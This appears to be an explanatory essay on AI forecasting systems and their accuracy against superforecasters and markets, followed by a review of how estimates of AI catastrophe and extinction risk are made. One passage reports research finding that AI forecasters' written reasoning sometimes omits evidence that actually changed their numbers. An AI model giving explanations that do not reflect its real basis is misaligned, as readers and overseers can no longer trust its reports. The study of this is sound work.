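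An experiment could fill the gap cheaply. Researchers would give everyone the same 70% forecast for the same Senate race, label it at random as coming from a model, a market or a commentator, and record the weight of advice, which measures how far people move their own estimates toward the forecast. They would pay participants by Brier score to discourage careless answers, and show half of them each source's track record to see whether it changed whom they followed. The commentator would be the hardest source to include, because the measure requires a number and the researchers would usually have to invent one that the pundit never gave.

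## The record of AI forecasters

People who get advice from an AI system tend to shift their views a good part of the way toward it, so the accuracy of these systems matters. An AI forecaster uses a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, to research a question and return a probability. In spring 2025, a team of professional human forecasters clearly beat a team of the best AI forecasters, but a year later the difference was too small to detect.

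### How an AI forecaster works

A language model learns from text that stops at its training cutoff date, so it has no information about later events unless somebody supplies it. Developers therefore use an ordinary program, called a scaffold, to guide the model through research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the system that one company, Cassi AI, uses. The program splits the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, collects recent documents and discards those that are stale or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts from the remaining documents, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

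The instructions to the model can be short. Metaculus, the forecasting site, gives all its own systems the same ones. The model has to write down how much time remains, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The model is also told that good forecasters lean toward the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. It states a probability only after these steps.

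Developers improve AI forecasts mainly by adding research and averaging. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, winning systems used an average of about 1.7 research sources, such as a news search service, while the others used 1.0. Most winners also combined several forecasts, corrected for past miscalibration and capped extreme probabilities. Good software around the language model improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the model itself, but it could not make up for a weak model.

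Models do much worse without research. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 questions that Polymarket had already settled. On the questions settled since mid-2025, four versions of Anthropic's Claude had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216. The Claude models improved little on that, and newer versions did no better than older ones.

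### The common cold in 2040

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) tested a finished system from the company FutureSearch on a question with no obvious answer. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started three subagents (copies of the model that each research one part of the question) and after five minutes returned 7%, with written reasons and 212 sources, for $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

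The agreement is some evidence that neither system misread the question or made a large error. If one had given 40%, at least one of them would have been badly wrong. The agreement also shows that the public can now get, in minutes, an answer close to one that would otherwise require finding and paying a specialist.

The agreement cannot show that 7% is right. As Goldman argued about experts, a second forecaster's agreement adds little if both would have agreed even when wrong. All three could have read about the same failed cold vaccines, which would have led almost anyone to give a low number.

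The result in 2040 will not show whether FutureSearch was right to give a 7% chance that colds will halve. If they do not halve, the 7% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.005, and a 2% forecast would have scored even better. Telling the two apart would take a large number of similar long shots, of which about seven in a hundred would come true if 7% were right and two in a hundred if 2% were. FutureSearch also notes that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so there may never be a clear result to score.

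### Against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs the longest series of direct comparisons. Companies and hobbyists enter AI forecasters, which the site calls bots, in a tournament with prize money. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professionals with strong records, the "Pros", answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the combined forecast of the Pros with that of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question the score is

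100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

so 0 means a draw and a negative number means that the Pros did better. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual result about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for instance 57% where the Pros gave 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
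| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The scores come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), and the intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. The last interval is calculated from that p-value. The summer gap was smaller than the spring one, but the estimate was less precise. Either team could be about 6 points better, so the result does not prove that the two are equal.

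The change from −20 to about −1 is far too large to be luck, although the questions also changed. The bots look worse in individual rankings than in team comparisons. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring 2026, and four of the ten did in summer.

The result also applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots that entered in summer 2026 scored −12.08, which corresponds to giving 62% where the Pros gave 70%. Averaging more bots helps only while the added ones are good. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. Anyone who picks an AI forecaster without checking its record should expect a result closer to the large team's.

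Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can join. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first, de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. AI systems took the top two places when the Cup ended in September, the first AI win in the competition, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

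A bot's high rank in a Metaculus Cup can overstate its skill, because many people who enter answer only a few questions, and a bot that keeps answering easily passes them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a plain Metaculus bot came 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd against the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

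### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The p-value for the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, and for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was between 0.14 and 0.16. On the market questions, Cassi's system scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast, and it was the first named AI system to do so.

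The people in this comparison made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts from superforecasters who worked mostly alone, whereas Good Judgment's own superforecasters discuss questions in teams and update their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of the human data as a caveat and planned a new round for fall 2026.

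The newer AI systems and the superforecasters also never answered the same market questions, so ForecastBench compares them by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173 (lower is better), while Cassi's difference was −0.0220 (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). Concluding that Cassi did better assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. Even under that assumption, the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

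Nobody yet knows whether AI forecasters can do much better than trained people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that they will not meaningfully do so on events such as elections, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. The small gaps between AI and human forecasters in 2026 fit this view, but they would also fit if AI were still improving and in the middle of overtaking humans. Alexander expects the next year or two to settle the question.

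### Against market prices

A layperson who can look up a market price for free needs to know whether an AI forecaster improves on it. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market price for its market questions, so anybody could earn a respectable score by repeating that price. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with this strategy and found that 442 did significantly worse. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that was demonstrably better.

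ForecastBench scores forecasts on an index equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100, after adjusting for question difficulty. Always forecasting 50% scores about 50. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Some of the strongest entries also stayed very close to the price. In one, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of it, although Dominus notes that a resemblance does not prove copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some wrote that they had used them.

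The 2026 football World Cup provided a cleaner test, because nobody could have known the results in advance. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to research each of the 104 matches about a day before kickoff and give the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Their Brier scores, added up over the three outcomes, ranged from 0.4705 to 0.4828, where lower is better. The bookmakers' odds scored 0.4688, and giving each outcome a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.667.

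None of the four systems beat the odds, but the best came close enough that luck could easily explain the ranking. On another common measure, which scores the logarithm of the probability, Grok and Claude did slightly better than the odds. The most likely reason the scores were so close is that the systems were largely restating the odds. Their probabilities for the first-listed team correlated with the bookmakers' at 0.97 to 0.99.

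The betting results varied far more, from a loss of 18% for Claude to a gain of 10.3% for Grok. Claude cited the odds in every forecast but bet against the favorite 58% of the time, which lost it money. Grok's gain is little evidence of skill, because a flat $100 bet on the favorite in every match would have earned 10% in this tournament, where favorites did unusually well.

Good Judgment describes a similar result from the Financial Times, which tested an AI system on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system only matched the market and, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on tools that track market prices. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters beat the market on the same kind of decision, and also in the company's comparison with Polymarket.

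An AI forecaster that matches the market price by reading it adds nothing for someone who can also read the price. It could be more useful on questions that no market covers, such as how common colds will be in 2040, but its accuracy is hardest to establish on those questions.

### What the start-ups say they have earned

Companies that sell AI forecasts make much bolder claims. Alexander met a founder at a conference who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said a portfolio was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes them, but founders have a strong interest in telling such stories, and FutureSearch, which claims to be beating the stock market, gave Alexander access to its product.

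If the Kalshi figures are right, luck alone would be a poor explanation for the profit. In a fair market, no strategy has more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. But an outsider would need the full list of trades to check whether the founder added money along the way or had other accounts that lost. Alexander's essay is also inconsistent about the size of the gain. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money by about 57,000, but the essay later says Preseen multiplied its money by 100,000.

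Even a real profit would not show that a system's probabilities are good in general. A program can make money by reacting to news before other traders do, or by finding badly priced contracts in small markets. Neither skill helps a member of the public who asks about an election months away.

### How a score can mislead

Leakage is the most serious fault in tests that use past events. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two routes. The model may have learned the result from its training text, or the system may find it during research, for example in an article published after the supposed date of the forecast.

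Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how much models benefit from having seen outcomes in training. Fifteen models estimated the chances of events on the prediction market Manifold without searching the web. On 208 questions, many of them settled before the models' training cutoffs, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the ten large ones. On 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff, the gap shrank to 8.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Much of the large models' apparent forecasting skill on the first set probably came from memory of the outcomes.

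The average of all fifteen models scored 0.313 on the clean questions, worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. Manifold's prices were far more accurate than the models, even when Douven used the price from the date of each model's cutoff.

Researchers can easily miss some leakage. Li and colleagues treat questions settled after June 2025 as new to all four Claude models, but they list later cutoffs for three of them, the latest in January 2026. Some of those questions may therefore not have been new, which makes the small advantage over the base rate even less impressive.

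The safest remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as Metaculus and the World Cup study did. *Prediction Arena* (2026) also gives models real money to trade on live markets. But researchers who want results soon have to ask about events that will end soon. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were all settled by the end of May, so success there is weak evidence that a model can forecast events in 2040.

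Another problem is that easy questions make a mediocre forecaster look nearly as good as an excellent one. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a 3% chance, a forecaster who says 3% can expect a Brier score of 0.0291, and one who says 5% can expect 0.0295.

People who pick a winner after seeing the scores can also mistake luck for skill. Dominus estimates that 90 of the 527 ForecastBench entries might be about as accurate as the market. By luck alone, about two of those 90 should appear significantly better than the market, and two did, Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus still takes both seriously because other people had singled them out beforehand. That reason is weaker for Cassi, since the institute had chosen its system for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

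Metaculus chooses the ten best bots for its team by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team by being lucky on the questions used to compare the team with the Pros.

### Whether written reasons help

Unlike most pundits, AI forecasters write down their reasons at length. FutureSearch based its 7% forecast partly on the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, 50 years of failed vaccines, and the likelihood that few people would use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. Readers can check each of these and follow a link to the 2025 trial in which germ-killing ultraviolet light did not significantly reduce infections.

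The system's reasons still do not show how it reached its number. It explained that several hard things must all happen, but gave no probability for any of them. Its explanation would fit a forecast of 6%, if there were three independent steps with a 40% chance each, or 17%, if each had a 55% chance.

The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested this by removing a piece of evidence and asking for the forecast again. In 23% of the cases where the evidence mattered most, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. When the researchers planted misleading evidence, the written reasoning left out its influence only 2.9% of the time. Stated probabilities were also often miscalibrated. Probes, small programs that read a model's internal state, were better at estimating how likely a forecast was to be right, but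 only someone with access to the model's internals can use them.

Good prose is weak evidence of a good forecast when people write it, too. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used language models to rate the reasoning behind more than 55,000 forecasts from an earlier tournament. The ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, so they accounted for about 3.6% (0.19²) of its variation. They predicted accuracy better than older methods of scoring text, but they are little help to someone reading a single explanation.

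In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when it gave persuasive explanations than when it gave neutral ones or none.

Written reasons are more useful when readers can compare them with other forecasts and, later, with the result. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, makes this possible on its page *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The page shows probabilities and reasons from three companies' AI systems next to forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, and keeps questions up after they are settled. Readers can also use the researchers' method of asking the same system again with one fact changed. If changing a supposedly decisive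 fact hardly changes the probability, the explanation is suspect.

### When the systems make the same mistakes

Checking one AI forecaster against another helps only if the two make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, none of which could search the web. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. All three also tended to overestimate the probability of "yes".

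The formula that Grimmer and colleagues used for state forecasts also applies here. Averaging a forecast with two equally accurate ones removes only 15% of the error variance if the correlation between the forecasts' errors is 0.77, but more than half if it is 0.2.

The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how much the models share a bias. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the result, and the result is the same for everyone. If two forecasters independently forecast 20% and the event happens, both have an error of −0.8, even if neither reasoned badly. Spiro also took the human figure from other research instead of measuring it on the same questions.

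Newer systems that search the web still tend to agree. At the World Cup, the four assistants had the same favorite in 92% of matches. All four were wrong in eight matches, each time after backing the favorite, as with Brazil against Norway. Some of these shared errors are unavoidable, because any sensible forecaster favors the stronger team, which sometimes loses.

Douven found that combining models helps most when they make different errors. A formula that weighted fifteen models based on past questions scored 0.241 on the clean questions, against 0.313 for their simple average. The largest weights went to models whose errors were unlike the others', and a model's own accuracy had little effect on its weight. Developers have begun to do something similar. One entrant in Metaculus' spring tournament included Grok in its mixture because Grok's errors had a low correlation with those of the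 other models.

For the question about colds, this makes the human superforecaster's 5% to 10% a better second opinion than Preseen's 8.8%, as long as the superforecaster did not ask an AI first. That is becoming harder to guarantee. De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis.

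## What estimates of AI risk rest on

An AI risk estimate is a number for the chance or size of a harm from AI, from a narrow misuse event to human extinction. Nobody has a track record at forecasting extinction, so these estimates have to rest on something else, mainly surveys of AI researchers, panels of forecasters and experts, models of how fast AI will advance, step-by-step analyses of one particular harm, or forecasts by AI systems. All five involve judgment, but they differ in how much of it outsiders can see and in how soon events will test it.

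### Surveys of AI researchers

In the largest survey, from 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. An earlier survey had put that date at 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, leaves open whether the change reflects real progress or an old habit of expecting human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, a range that includes the 24 years between 2023 and 2047.

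"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey in which researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording. When asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a median date of 2047. When others were asked about every occupation, the median was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The median chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. When the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause, the median rose to 10%, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

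Readers of the survey see the median and spread of the answers but not the respondents' reasons. They can check the milestone forecasts as AI reaches each milestone. But the main extinction question had no deadline, so the passage of time can never show that a high answer was wrong.

### Panels of forecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, from the Australian trade site IDM, cited the tournament but gave only a figure "near 3 per cent".

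The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe, one that kills at least 10% of humanity, at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Panelists explain their answers in writing, which makes this method less opaque than a survey. But the median combines the forecasts of people who disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding paper, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

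Forecasts of test scores and company revenue can be checked within a year or two, and the tournament's next batch of questions can be checked in 2030. For vaguer questions, the Forecasting Research Institute lets its panel vote on the answer. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all desk work. If that happens, the median expert gives even odds that it happens by 2050, which implies a chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by then.

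Putting a question to a vote makes it resolvable, but the forecast is then about what panelists will believe, which is easy to confuse with what will happen. After readers complained about the framing of one such question, the institute corrected its report and the announcement *Introducing LEAP*.

Waiting until 2030 may not settle much of the disagreement about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through the dispute together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would reduce their disagreement most. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

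### A model with many assumptions

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its models forecast when AI will reach certain abilities, not the probability of a catastrophe. Most risk estimates depend on these dates, because a danger that requires very capable AI can't occur before that AI exists.

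The 2025 model relied on the "time horizon", the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The evaluation organisation METR measures it. In one version of the model, the horizon took 4.5 months to double, and every later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

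The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that, under the model, even an AI that could only manage nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman programmer before 2030. The model attached no uncertainty to the 10% figure, one of its most influential numbers.

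Eli Lifland, one of the model's makers, accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* defends publishing a flawed model because it lets others see and criticize the reasoning. The makers have a point, since titotal found the problem by reading their published code, which no one could have done with a survey median.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and added methods based on revenue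 and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of test scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The implied speedup from AI is then roughly

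1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

If AI had caused half the acceleration, the speedup would be 1.45.

Less than three months earlier, a speedup of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the project's model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median arrival date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all concluded that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

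The filtering step is the weakest part of the argument because METR's estimate had just shown that the model was probably wrong about something, and selecting its luckiest runs doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the forecast dates a lot.

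Some of the evidence is also secret. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the supporting details from the public version of its report. Outsiders may struggle to score the forecast even after its deadline at the end of 2027. The project defines the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, and only the company knows which it would choose.

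### Working through the steps of one harm

Other researchers estimate one harm at a time. For cyberattacks, a simple version of the calculation is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The total is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four numbers by half, the total is multiplied by 1.5⁴, to about $506 million. Errors compound the same way, so an analyst who overestimates each number by half will overestimate the damage about fivefold.

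*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, contains nine models of this kind. Each divides an attack into stages. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how much an AI with a given test score would help at each stage. This method is the most open of the five because readers can dispute any single number, but the numbers are still judgments. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed five research traditions and held a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's unanswered questions.

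A model that forecasts next year's damage from cyberattacks could build a record fairly quickly because attacks happen every day, but engineered epidemics are much rarer. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts expected that controls on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back close to its original level.

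The condition in that forecast was easy to check. Most of the experts had not expected AI to match the virologists before 2030, but tests in 2025 indicated that an OpenAI model already had. The risk figures are much harder to check. Each year without such an epidemic favors an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of 0.997 / 0.985, so about 250 such years would be needed to favor the lower figure by a factor of 20.

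### Estimates from AI forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk estimates made entirely by AI. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median probability from four leading language models. The system runs every week, and each model does its own web research and writes a short rationale.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) puts the median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, as of September 10, at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times those of the human expert panel. For 2050, the individual models ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). All four models come from Anthropic and OpenAI, so they probably share many errors.

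The estimates for different dates also fit together oddly. If the risk is 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030, the yearly risk must rise about fourteenfold as soon as the first year ends. The models may have forecast this jump because AI is improving quickly, or they may have answered each question separately without making the answers consistent. A reader cannot tell which from the medians.

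The models' rationales are public, but as with other AI forecasts, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the number. Little of AIRO's headline forecast can be scored soon. If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, the result will favor the human experts' 0.3% over AIRO's 0.47% by a factor of 1.002. The first useful check comes on March 10, 2027. The models' median forecast was that the best AI system would score 176 on an index of AI capabilities by then.

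### How the forecasts about AI have fared

Most forecasts that can be scored are about what AI can do and how much it earns. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI progress over the past 18 months with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

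Many of the panel's forecasts failed within months. Experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a time horizon of about three and a half hours at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after that survey closed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total reached $100 billion by July.

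Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for this, with the $1 million Millennium problems as examples. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Todd, who expected fast progress, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as that summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening in 2026. A 5% forecast for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

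Some forecasts of AI progress have been too low and others too high. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a difficult math test was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%, but forecasts for a cybersecurity test were 20 points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey of 352 researchers and judged their dates for 32 milestones to be about right overall. An analysis for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or jobs by now.

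*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most numerical measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. A grade can change with the baseline used. For example, time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

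Company leaders look worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions about AI. By September, only one of the five predictions it had settled had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd is more lenient, suggesting that what leaders expected within six months would take six to 18. Todd would therefore see a prediction that came true a year late as mildly optimistic, though the Ledger would count it as a miss. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also too few to judge anyone by.

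### Whether a good general record carries over

These results cast doubt on trusting whoever has the best general record. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics and economics, where things usually change slowly and expecting little change works well. That habit hurts their forecasts of AI test scores, which have been rising quickly. The same bias may affect AI forecasters, since Metaculus tells its bots to lean toward the status quo.

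The 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
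| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The results on the four questions favored the experts by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The combined evidence is probably closer to a single factor of three or four than to their product, about 65, because the questions were not independent. AI was progressing faster than expected on all of them, much as one polling error can decide several states.

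The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which would make them seem more accurate about AI than about carbon capture. Over all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

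For questions about AI capabilities, a forecasting record on similar questions deserves more weight than a general one, and extending the trend is a good starting point. But that record may not help in judging forecasts of catastrophe. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks.

Skill at forecasting technology may not extend to politics either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the world of 2026. The essay was largely right about chatbots, AI agents and the size of training runs, and largely wrong about AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would have centralized its AI companies by mid-2026. Two works by one forecaster and his collaborators prove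 little in general, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that forecasters can extend a curve of computing power and have no such curve for how Congress will react to an accident.

A catastrophe from very capable AI requires both the AI and a failure to control it or to stop people misusing it:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable enough) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

The forecasts scored so far mostly bear on how soon sufficiently capable AI will arrive. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 25% chance of such AI by 2050 and a 4% chance of catastrophe if it came, which makes 1% overall. If recent progress raises the chance of arrival to 75%, the overall estimate should rise to 3%, unless the forecaster has a reason to lower the 4%. A company leader who was right about the speed of progress has earned some trust on when capable AI will arrive, but hardly any on whether it would cause a catastrophe.

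### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who doubt that AI will far surpass human forecasters, made the best-known case against using extinction estimates. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that all the usual ways of justifying a probability fail here. An insurer can count past car accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids with physics and a record of past impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and the estimates made that way vary enormously:

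| Who | Event caused by AI | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Deaths of at least 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
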